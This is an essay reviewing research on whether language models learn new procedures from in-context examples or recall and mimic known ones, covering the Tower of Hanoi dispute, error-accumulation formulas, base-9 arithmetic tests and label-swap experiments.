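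Their theoretical argument gives less support to the mimicry reading. They prove that if each step has a fixed chance of error, the chance of a correct final answer shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. But this applies equally to a model that uses the right algorithm but makes occasional errors. They also found that models often computed a step correctly from an earlier number that was wrong. They interpreted this as an inability to combine steps, although a single early error in a correct procedure would produce the same pattern.

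Failure on shorter problems is even harder to explain as slips, because a shorter problem offers fewer chances to make one. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found such failures in small models that they trained from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet (APPLE became NCCYR), and the other moved the first letter to the end (APPLE became PPLEA). Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on both three-letter and five-letter strings. These models often added or removed letters to make their solutions the same length as those in their training data.

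The models also failed on unfamiliar combinations of the two operations. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they got 100% of problems completely right on familiar pairs but only 0.01% on the fourth. In some cases, they wrote correct intermediate steps and then a wrong answer. In others, they applied the operations in the wrong order and still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. The steps were therefore a poor guide to whether the models could do the task.

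These are clear cases of mimicry, but they are limited evidence about models that learn from prompts. Training only on four-letter strings doesn't show a model that strings can have other lengths, just as three sums without a carry don't show how to carry. Zhao and colleagues also repaired the failure quickly by fine-tuning a model on data that included about 0.015% of the unfamiliar kind. They found similar failures after fine-tuning two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's weights, so it may create behavior that a few examples in a prompt would not.

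### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) applied the argument to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They tested the models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, checker swapping and a river crossing. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

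Two other results made this look like more than ordinary difficulty. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. And when the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle in the prompt, accuracy didn't improve. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps even when given them.

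The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi contained a solved example with three disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so it wasn't simply copying the example, and its accuracy collapsed only well beyond three disks. If it was mimicking anything, it was probably solutions from its training data, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many disks those involved.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment treated running out of output tokens as a failure to reason. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution for 12 disks fits within a 64,000-token limit, but one for 13 does not. The models failed well before reaching that limit. Lawsen argued that they chose to stop early, and quoted a model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

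That may explain some of the short answers, but Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made wrong moves long before the end. The first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

Lawsen's second objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, was clearly right. The puzzle involves pairs of actors and agents, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, it has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the experiment had counted those cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

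Slips over a long sequence can't explain that failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The model evidently had no reliable method for this puzzle, but the solved example in the prompt didn't demonstrate one. The example had only two pairs. With three pairs and a boat for two, every solution includes a crossing by two actors without their agents, which never happens in the example.

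Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only river crossings that have a solution. It could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The puzzles the model struggled with have shorter solutions, but finding them takes more searching.

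To test whether output length explained the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. This is good evidence against the length explanation, but not against slips in individual moves, because splitting the 255 moves for eight disks into short requests doesn't reduce the number that have to be right.

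Finally, Lawsen reported that several models did very well on 15 disks when they could write a short program that printed the moves, though there were too few trials for a firm figure. The result suggests that the models knew the algorithm in some form, so the argument's fourth step, that failing models must lack the algorithm, looks wrong for this puzzle. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, and a model could reproduce one from memory without being able to follow it. Models can also state a rule correctly and then fail to carry it out.

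### Was it a build-up of small errors?

A fixed error rate doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results very well. A model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles must get about 99.8% of its moves right. At that rate, it should solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, far more than the models did, so accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles. A fixed error rate would also mean that the first mistake comes after the same number of moves on average, regardless of the number of disks, though individual runs would vary widely. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

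To write the next token, a model has to pick out the relevant earlier tokens and ignore the others. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that models do this slightly imprecisely, and that the errors build up with the length of the task until they produce a wrong token. Accuracy would then stay close to 100% as tasks get longer, up to a point, and fall steeply after that, even without a failure of reasoning.

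Their formula has two parameters. One, r, represents the basic rate of error, and the other, q, is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If we choose r so that a model solves 95% of puzzles with 31 moves, the formula predicts that it will solve only 4% of those with 255. That is much closer to the collapse Shojaee and colleagues saw, although I picked q for simplicity and didn't fit it to their data.

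Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models an explicit rule for which disk to move and labelled the disks in random order, to prevent the models from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Their formula fitted this decline well, while a constant, independent error rate fitted it poorly.

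Both teams supplied an algorithm, and accuracy still collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues attributed this to limited reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli attributed it to accumulated errors. I think the result weakens one version of the mimicry argument, because if the models had failed only because they lacked the algorithm, supplying it should have helped. Raju and Netrapalli's curve fits the results well, but that doesn't prove that errors build up in the way they describe, since a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many steep declines.

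Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added numbers without being told which method to use. The model's errors varied erratically as the numbers got longer. When the prompt made it follow one procedure, the formula fitted again. The researchers suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, it had several ways to add but applied none of them consistently, and neither "has the algorithm" nor "mimics" describes that well.

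### Newer models on the same puzzles

Models can now solve much harder problems on some of these tasks, including block stacking. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response while being right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate were fixed, it would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model can add numbers in groups and doesn't have to work through them in order.

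Newer models still reach a point where accuracy drops quickly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, checkers and river crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one type of puzzle didn't carry over to the others.

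Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, reasoning that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that matched patterns would collapse abruptly. But the table of disks shows that a model with a fixed error rate can also collapse abruptly. They give the formula pⁿ for the Tower of Hanoi themselves and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. They also define the threshold for collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Any declining curve has a steepest point, so finding one reveals little about how the model solved the puzzle.

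### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real conditions. People who know the grammar of their language still lose track of long sentences. Similarly, most adults know how to multiply 7,869 by 4,327 but would get it wrong in their heads, because they would forget one partial product while working out the next. We don't conclude that they were only imitating multiplication, partly because many of them could do it with pencil and paper.

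Something similar happens with language models. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the dictionary in one response. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add more than 100. But a model that writes out its steps is like a person with pencil and paper, so the comparison with mental arithmetic does less to explain its failures. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, whereas the models without reasoning got worse.

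One objection to this defence is that it can excuse any failure. If every wrong answer counts as a slip, no result could show that a model lacks the procedure, and the claim that it has one becomes empty. I think the objection is right unless the excuse leads to a prediction that could turn out false. If a person fails because of limited memory, they should succeed with paper. Likewise, if a model fails because of slips, it should be highly accurate on single steps when the previous steps are correct. If it fails because of the output limit, it should succeed when the answer is shorter. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the prediction about shorter answers, and it failed.

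Defenders of the mimicry explanation should also say beforehand which mistakes a model that was only copying would make. Otherwise, the explanation can account for almost any mistake.

### When failure does count

A failure is evidence of mimicry only if the problem has a solution, the answer fits within the output limit, the grader can read the answer, and the demonstrations show every operation the problem needs. In *NPHardEval*, the grader couldn't read many of the answers.

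The experimenter then needs to know how often the model makes mistakes on problems the same size as the examples. Suppose it solves 98% of sums with five columns. It gets about 99.6% of the columns right, so it should solve nearly 98% of sums with six columns and about 92% with twenty. A score of 85% on twenty columns would be only mildly surprising, since step accuracy often declines a little as a solution gets longer. A score of 50% on six columns would be strong evidence that the model's method fails on sums longer than the examples, especially if the model still got the sixth column wrong when given the correct answers for the first five. The evidence would be stronger still if the same thing happened with several different sets of examples.

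When scores don't show whether a model has learned the algorithm, the pattern of its errors can. Suppose the worked examples use the invented addition, in which a full column carries 2 to the next column instead of 1, and have at most three columns. A model that knows the rule but sometimes misapplies it will make scattered mistakes in any column. If it instead carries 2 correctly in the first three columns and then stops carrying, it has copied the length of the examples along with the rule.

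## Is the model learning a procedure or recognising one it already knows?

In most experiments so far, models recognise procedures they already know more than they learn new ones. Larger models can also learn a new mapping from a prompt, but they usually build it from categories or operations they already had. A model that succeeds at every level of difficulty could be doing either.

Suppose a prompt demonstrates binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, on lists of eight numbers, and the model then searches a list of a thousand correctly. The model may have learned the rule from the examples, or it may have already known binary search, which is taught in introductory programming courses, and needed the examples only to see what the user wanted. GPT-4 Turbo solved every array-search problem in *NPHardEval* without any examples.

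### Recognition as a choice among known tasks

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, describe recognition as a weighted sum over the tasks a model knows:

P(answer) = sum over known tasks of P(task, given the prompt) × P(answer, if that is the task)

Suppose a model can do both ordinary addition and carry-free addition, and gives the ordinary kind a probability of 99% when it reads a plus sign. Three demonstrations without a carry fit both kinds equally well, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 and the model answers 58 + 67 with 125. A fourth demonstration is 58 + 27 = 75. Carry-free addition gives this answer, while ordinary addition would produce it only through a slip, say once in a thousand times. The odds are now about 10 to 1 in favour of carry-free addition, and the most likely answer to 58 + 67 becomes 15.

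The model could already apply both rules before it was given the one example that changed its answer. A quick response to demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a new procedure.

### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues tried to measure recognition and learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They gave models 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations from 16 text classification datasets, in three versions. The "gold" version had the correct labels. The "random" version had random labels, like those in the 2022 experiments, so a model could only recognise the task. The "abstract" version consistently replaced each label with a number, letter or symbol, much like the "foo" and "bar" labels Wei, Lu and colleagues used, and its wording didn't describe the task.

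Even abstract labels can have associations from training. The researchers found that "0" had some association with negative, so they drew a new pairing of symbols and labels for every prompt.

They tested models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights: four sizes of GPT-3, four of LLaMA and six of OPT, an open family from Meta. Scores with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, and even the smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. Scores with abstract labels rose steeply with both. Small models usually did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but the largest models did much better with abstract labels once they had 32 demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their correct-label scores after 16 demonstrations with abstract labels.

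Recognition seems to appear early and then stay level, while learning a mapping takes a large model and many examples. Performance also rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the abstract condition, though, a model might connect the symbol "1" to a concept it already has, such as a good review, and Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

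Recognition should also need very few examples. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, found this in eight models with up to 40 billion weights. When the models recognised the task and no example resembled the question, a single example worked much better than an instruction, and further examples added very little. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the exact label was the model's first choice out of its whole vocabulary, so the first example may have helped mainly by showing what an answer looks like.

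### Do the two abilities compete during training?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied the same three kinds of label to snapshots of eleven open models taken during training. They recorded competition whenever one ability rose and the other fell, each by more than a point, between two snapshots. They measured its intensity as the points one ability lost for each point the other gained. Every model showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time.

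Competition was generally less intense in larger models, perhaps because they have more capacity for both abilities. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59.

This is weak evidence that recognition and learning compete. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, and with only eleven models, a correlation of −0.59 is just short of statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The snapshots do make it more plausible that recognition and learning are separate abilities, since one can improve while the other declines.

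### Combining known tasks

Li and colleagues compared three explanations of in-context learning. A model might select a task from its training, use a general method for learning new tasks from examples, or combine several known tasks into a new one.

To test whether a model only selects from tasks it learned in training, researchers replaced the labels in three classification datasets with arbitrary words, so that "negative" might become "bar". With few demonstrations, the largest Llama 2 model scored near chance. With more, its score rose above 80% and matched its score with normal labels on two of the datasets. A model that could only select tasks from training shouldn't be able to do this, because its training data almost certainly contained no reviews labelled this way.

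To test whether the model was using a general learning method, the researchers kept the labels but used a fixed rule to turn the words in the reviews into unrelated text, so "cold movie" might become "lorem ipsum". The text could still be used to predict the labels, but the model stayed near or below chance however many demonstrations it received. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that here used only word counts, scored about 50% after the same demonstrations, compared with 41% for guessing.

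That nine-point margin suggests the disguised task was barely learnable from so few examples. The model's failure is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks a general learning method, though it does suggest the model relied heavily on the words' meanings.

Li and colleagues favour the third explanation, in which the model judges the review as usual and then swaps "negative" for "bar". Across 500 random word swaps, the model tended to do better on the whole task when it was better at the swap alone, though the correlations were modest, between about 0.3 and 0.4. Familiar swaps were also easier. On a dataset with many categories, the model scored 96% when the new labels were synonyms of the old ones and 60% when they were random words.

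They also suggest that a seemingly arbitrary swap may be a chain of familiar ones, such as "adamant" to "firm" to "company". This makes the theory hard to test, because a long enough chain of synonyms can connect a great many pairs of words. A simpler possibility is that the model finds each category's new label in the prompt, where the examples already show it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop this simpler explanation in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They propose that the model first predicts what kind of review it has been given, then finds a demonstration of the same kind and copies its label. If so, success with abstract labels shows that the model can look up the right label, and the "task learning" that Pan and colleagues measured may be mostly this kind of lookup.

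To test this, researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial data, in which a linear rule determined each input's category and each category had an arbitrary label. After training on a wide enough range of labels, the models could handle labels that weren't in the training data, as long as the rule was still linear. When the researchers switched to a quadratic rule, training on more labels no longer helped.

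A similar experiment left out the labels. Small models trained only on linear functions received examples of a curved one. With enough examples, they made about the same errors as a linear formula fitted to those examples, so they were adjusting the kind of function they knew rather than finding the new kind. The experiment demonstrates what selection looks like, but it doesn't show how often large language models are limited to selection, because their training is far more varied.

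The same researchers tried two tests on Llama-3-8B. In one, the model had to answer a question and spell the answer backwards, so "France" should give "siraP". It gave "ecnarF" more often, which they attribute to reversing the given word being a more familiar task. But that task also takes one step instead of two, so familiarity may not be the reason. In the other test, a random linear rule sorted words into ten groups, using the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The demonstrations in this test gave only answers, so it can't show what the model would do with worked examples.

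### Between recall and learning

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, argue that models recall and learn at the same time, in proportions that depend on the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to estimate used-car prices, medical insurance costs and students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. Each prompt gave up to three facts about a case, such as a car's mileage. There were four versions:

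| Version | Names of the facts | Answers in the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Shown | None | Recall |
| Named | Shown | Correct | Recall and learning |
| Anonymous | Hidden | Correct | Mainly learning |
| Randomised | Shown | Random numbers | Recall, with misleading examples |

The randomised version gave the worst estimates, and they got worse as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. So the models were using the answers in the examples, even when relying on prior knowledge of car prices would have produced better estimates. Random labels hurt performance much less in many of the 2022 sentiment tests.

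The anonymous version beat both the version with no examples and always guessing the average. Adding the names improved the estimates considerably with ten examples, but no longer helped with 100. This is good evidence that the models both learn from the examples and use prior knowledge to make up for having few of them. The admissions results fit this explanation. Without examples, the models mostly did no better than guessing the average, so they had little to recall, and adding the names made almost no difference.

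Hiding the names may not have prevented recall entirely. Extra facts improved the estimates made without names by amounts that didn't match how much those facts mattered, and the researchers suspect that some of the numbers were in the models' training data.

Nafar and colleagues also dispute the failure on disguised reviews, which they attribute to Llama 2's trouble with long prompts. They could be right, but their own experiment didn't repeat the earlier test. They hid the names of the facts and left the numbers unchanged, and their appendix wrongly describes the earlier test as a change of labels.

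### Addition in base 9

Another approach is to alter a familiar task so that recall gives the wrong answer, for example by asking for addition in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 58 and 67, we start with 8 + 7, which is fifteen, or one nine and six left over. We write 6 and carry 1. The next column is 5 + 6 + 1, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. The answer is 136, whereas base 10 addition gives 125.

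In about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 9, no column adds up to nine or more, so a model that ignores the new base will still get these right.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered eleven tasks in a similar way. The altered tasks included two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. On most altered tasks, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and a version of PaLM 2 did better than chance but much worse than on the ordinary versions. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

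A model might fail only because it misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers added an easier question that also depended on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in performance.

The strongest sign of recall is that all the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 and base 16 needs six extra digits. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen many more examples of them. If the models were using a general procedure that took the base as a setting, their accuracy shouldn't depend on how common the base is.

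Another result is more ambiguous. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but a model that used the same procedure in every base and made more slips in unfamiliar ones would show the same pattern. For example, if it got 99% of columns right in base 10 and 90% in base 9, going from two columns to four would lower its score from 98% to 96% in base 10 and from 81% to 66% in base 9.

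These tests stated the new rule in the prompt, so they show whether a known skill transfers, not whether examples can teach one. The researchers also gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition. The examples evidently added something that the instruction had not, because they narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases. But the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example.

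More recent evidence comes from smaller or open models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, after reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers). The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems whose rules contradicted known facts, and the smaller scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The paper attributes the drop to recitation, partly because the models' written reasoning reverted to the known facts. The scores alone wouldn't show this, since an unfamiliar rule can also make a problem harder.

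*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, on arithmetic in base 7 and base 10. The problems used numbers of up to ten digits, and each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of base 7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. These results differ in both the base and the operation, so they don't isolate the effect of the base.

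DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a very small model, got only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. Random guesses would almost never hit the right three- or four-digit answer, so the model could evidently carry out the base-7 procedure, but very unreliably. Neither "reciting" nor "reasoning" fully describes this behaviour.

The strongest models of late 2026 can probably do two-digit sums in base 9 reliably, but neither of these newer studies tested any of those models. If the models do succeed, that may be partly because their training data now contain more arithmetic in unusual bases, including discussions of this test.

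### What a baseline and an altered rule can rule out

A zero-shot baseline and an altered rule answer different questions, and each leaves something open.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High score without examples | That the model needed the examples | Whether examples could teach it something it didn't know |
| Low score without examples, high score with them | That the question alone was enough | The examples may only have identified the task or the form of the answer |
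| Correct answers under an altered rule | Recall of the usual answers | The model may have known the altered rule too, or followed a written instruction |
| Usual answers under an altered rule | That the model applied the new rule | It may have lacked the procedure or ignored the instruction |

A model can also get altered problems right by converting them into ones it already knows how to solve. To add 58 and 67 in base 9, for example, it could convert them to 53 and 61 in base 10, add those to get 114, and convert the total back to 136 in base 9.

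Combining the two tests solves some of these problems. The experimenter could show the altered rule only through worked examples and confirm that the model fails without them. A second prompt could show ordinary addition in the same layout. If the model follows the altered rule only after the altered examples, the layout can't be the cause. The rule might still have appeared in the training data, so some researchers invent new rules.

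### Does recombining known steps count as learning?

Suppose a pupil who can divide with a remainder sees a worked example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both 84 and 36. Dividing 84 by 36 leaves 12, and dividing 36 by 12 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 12. If the pupil can then do the same with 1,071 and 462, we would say they had learned an algorithm, even though they already knew every operation in it. Nearly all algorithms consist of simpler steps, so a definition of learning that excluded combining familiar steps in a new way would exclude most of what people learn in mathematics.

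It would also be a mistake to count every combination of known skills as learning a procedure. A model that judges a film review and writes "bar" instead of "negative" has combined a judgement with a new label, but the prompt supplied only the label. A worked example of Euclid's method also supplies the parts that make it an algorithm, which are the order of the steps, the rule for what to divide next and the point at which to stop.

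Recombining steps should therefore count as learning a procedure when the model gets the arrangement of the steps from the examples and that arrangement still works on larger problems than the examples show. The experiments with abstract labels and the regression tests don't meet this standard because their examples show no steps. The worked examples in base 9 come closer, but the prompt had already stated the base, and the researchers didn't test whether examples with short numbers helped with longer ones.

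A good test would be to vary the order of the steps. Doubling 47 and then adding the digits of the result gives 13, while adding the digits first and then doubling gives 22. A model may already know both orders of two steps, but ten different steps have more than 3.6 million possible orders. If a model reliably follows whichever order its worked examples show, it must be taking that order from the prompt, even if it already knows the individual steps.

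## Can a model find a rule that only the examples reveal?

A model can find some rules that only the examples reveal, but few experiments show this clearly. Often the prompt also states the rule in words, the examples fit several rules, or a simpler clue predicts the answers almost as well. In one large experiment, models from 2023 and 2024 did well on some simple rules after 50 to 100 labelled examples, but little better than guessing on others. Newer models can solve most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, where only a few examples show the rule.

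### Nine tasks and up to 100 examples

In that experiment, de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, started from a definition of learning. It adapts a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees examples from one distribution, P, and must then answer problems from another, Q. It has learned the task if its error rate on the new problems will very probably stay within a set limit:

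Pr(error on problems from Q ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the highest error rate we will accept, and δ is the probability we will accept of exceeding it. The condition must hold for any P and Q. Valiant's original condition is weaker because the new problems come from the same distribution as the examples, so a copied pattern can meet it. The stricter version is closer to what we expect of an algorithm. But the experimenter still chooses ε, so the condition doesn't determine whether 80% accuracy on a yes-or-no task counts as learning.

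The experiment tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE) on nine tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt. Each task had five test sets, one from the same distribution as the demonstrations and four that moved steadily further from it. On some tasks, the shift mostly made the problems longer. In the reversal task, for example, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567. In the parity task, the strings stayed at about 17 characters and only the pattern of zeros and ones changed. To check for memorisation, De Wynter also gave 5% of the problems the wrong label, so a model with the right rule would score about 95%.

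The table shows the best average score across the models, as a percentage. The last column gives the best result from conventional methods such as decision trees and small neural networks, where de Wynter tried them.

| Task | Best ordinary prompt | Nonsense instructions | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain abcabb? | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Does this path visit every point in the network once? | 89 | 68 | – |
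| Does the vending machine's final balance match the purchases? | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77 | 74 | – |
| Do these stack operations produce this string? | 73 | 56 | 72 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63 | 54 | – |
| Is the right half of the string the left half reversed? | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| What balance is left in the vending machine? | 16 | 8 | – |

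Guessing would score about 50% on every task but the last, so 61% on reversal is a poor result. The 16% isn't comparable with the other figures, because the model had to produce a number instead of choosing between two labels.

Most of the ordinary prompts revealed the rule. The parity prompt included the rule that the label is 1 if the number of zeros is even, and another version included the program that generated the strings. The best score on reversal came from worked examples combined with a description of the task. Because that score measures how well the models could apply a rule they had been given, it doesn't show whether they could have found the rule themselves.

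The nonsense instructions are a better test because only the examples describe the task. De Wynter replaced the description with random sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" but kept the examples. The models scored very low with few examples, but with 50 to 100 they did about as well on parity and on finding abcabb as they had with a proper description. They must therefore have taken something useful from the examples.

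The model may not have found the intended rule. The conventional method that scored 87% on abcabb was nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar strings it has seen. It never searches for a sequence of letters, so the strings that contained abcabb must have differed from the others in some cruder way. They may have been longer, since a longer string has more chances to contain the sequence. The parity strings may also have contained an easier clue, because a small neural network reached the maximum of 95% on them, and parity is usually very hard for such networks to learn from 2,000 examples.

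The conventional methods beat the language models' best average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried both. The comparison is uneven, because the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples and the language models saw at most 100.

Another result suggests that the models got less from the examples than the best scores imply. With bare examples, GPT-4o averaged 48% when every example in the prompt had the same label and 47% when the examples had both labels. Examples with only one label give much less information about where the boundary between yes and no lies, so if removing the other label doesn't lower the score, the model may not have been using the contrast between the two. De Wynter instead treats the result as a sign of robustness.

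### Is a drop of six points "brittle"?

De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is brittle when the test problems differ from the examples, especially with chain of thought. The evidence is the slope of accuracy across the five test sets, which averaged −1.4 with chain of thought and −0.4 with bare examples.

The paper doesn't give a unit for the slopes, but they are almost certainly in percentage points per test set. GPT-4o with chain of thought had a slope of −2.7, and its scores varied by about 4 points around their average. A steady fall of 2.7 points from each test set to the next would produce a spread of that size, whereas a fall of 2.7 points over a shift from 0 to 1 on de Wynter's scale would produce a spread of less than 1 point. There are four steps from the nearest set to the furthest, so the total drop is about 5.6 points with chain of thought, 1.6 with bare examples, and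 11 for GPT-4o with chain of thought.

Occasional slips could explain drops of this size. The strings in the abcabb task grew from an average of 40 characters to 179. A model that made slips at a constant rate per character and solved 96% of the shorter strings would solve about 83% of the longer ones.

Small drops don't show that a model is robust either, because the models averaged between 28% and 50% with bare examples and had little accuracy to lose. Random labels looked harmless in 2022 partly for the same reason.

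Part of the drop with chain of thought probably comes from a limit on output length. In the worked examples for the abcabb task, each character of the string takes a line of about 20 tokens, and the models could write at most 1,024 tokens, enough for about 50 characters. A model that followed the format would usually run out of space on the longer strings before it reached an answer. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, but found that when they were excluded, the sensitivity of chain of thought to the shift became "hard to spot".

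A control experiment with random labels supports this explanation. GPT-4o received random labels in both the examples and the test, so there was no rule to learn and accuracy should have stayed at 50%. With chain of thought, accuracy averaged 41% and fell by about 5 points from the nearest test set to the furthest. With real labels, it fell by about 12 points. The 5-point drop can't come from failing to apply a learned rule, and whatever caused it presumably also caused a good part of the 12-point drop.

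So "brittle" is too strong a word for these averages. The low scores before any shift are better evidence of weak learning. De Wynter left out reasoning models because an experimenter can't control the steps they write. De Wynter expects them to do better but still struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar distributions. The results are best read as describing models from 2023 and 2024 that mostly had to answer in three tokens or fewer.

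### Patterns of random tokens

Testing a model on random tokens makes it very unlikely that it has seen the test before and memorised the answers. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used random tokens to test Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, along with some Llama models. In the simplest task, a sequence of random tokens appears twice, and the model has to supply the token that followed it the first time. Pythia models with at least 410 million weights got between 93% and 100% of these right.

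But repeating a sequence takes very little inference. In a harder task, each example showed four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position. The model then had to copy the token in that position from a new set of four. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Token to copy | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
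| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

Choosing one of the four tokens at random would score 25%, and Pythia-12B did no better when the rule was to copy the second token. That rule is very simple, and a single example is enough to identify it. Both models were good at copying the first and last tokens. They seem to have had ready-made ways to pick out the ends of a list, but no general way to work out a position from examples. These are small models that answered without writing any steps, so current models may not fail in the same way.

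Niu and colleagues also found that the models copied rarer tokens less accurately. Pythia's training data is too large to count every token easily, so they estimated rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. The correlation between position and accuracy was about −0.7 or stronger in several of the larger models. During training, the models learned to copy common tokens first. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens then narrowed but never closed.

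They conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but isn't a symbolic algorithm, which would work the same way whatever the tokens were. I think the evidence against memorisation is good, but the evidence against an algorithm is weaker. Someone who can't read Chinese will make more mistakes copying Chinese characters than English letters, even though the procedure is the same. Similarly, a model may have trouble telling a token it has rarely seen apart from others, and so make mistakes while following a correct procedure. The failure to copy the second token is harder to explain this way, because the tokens were common.

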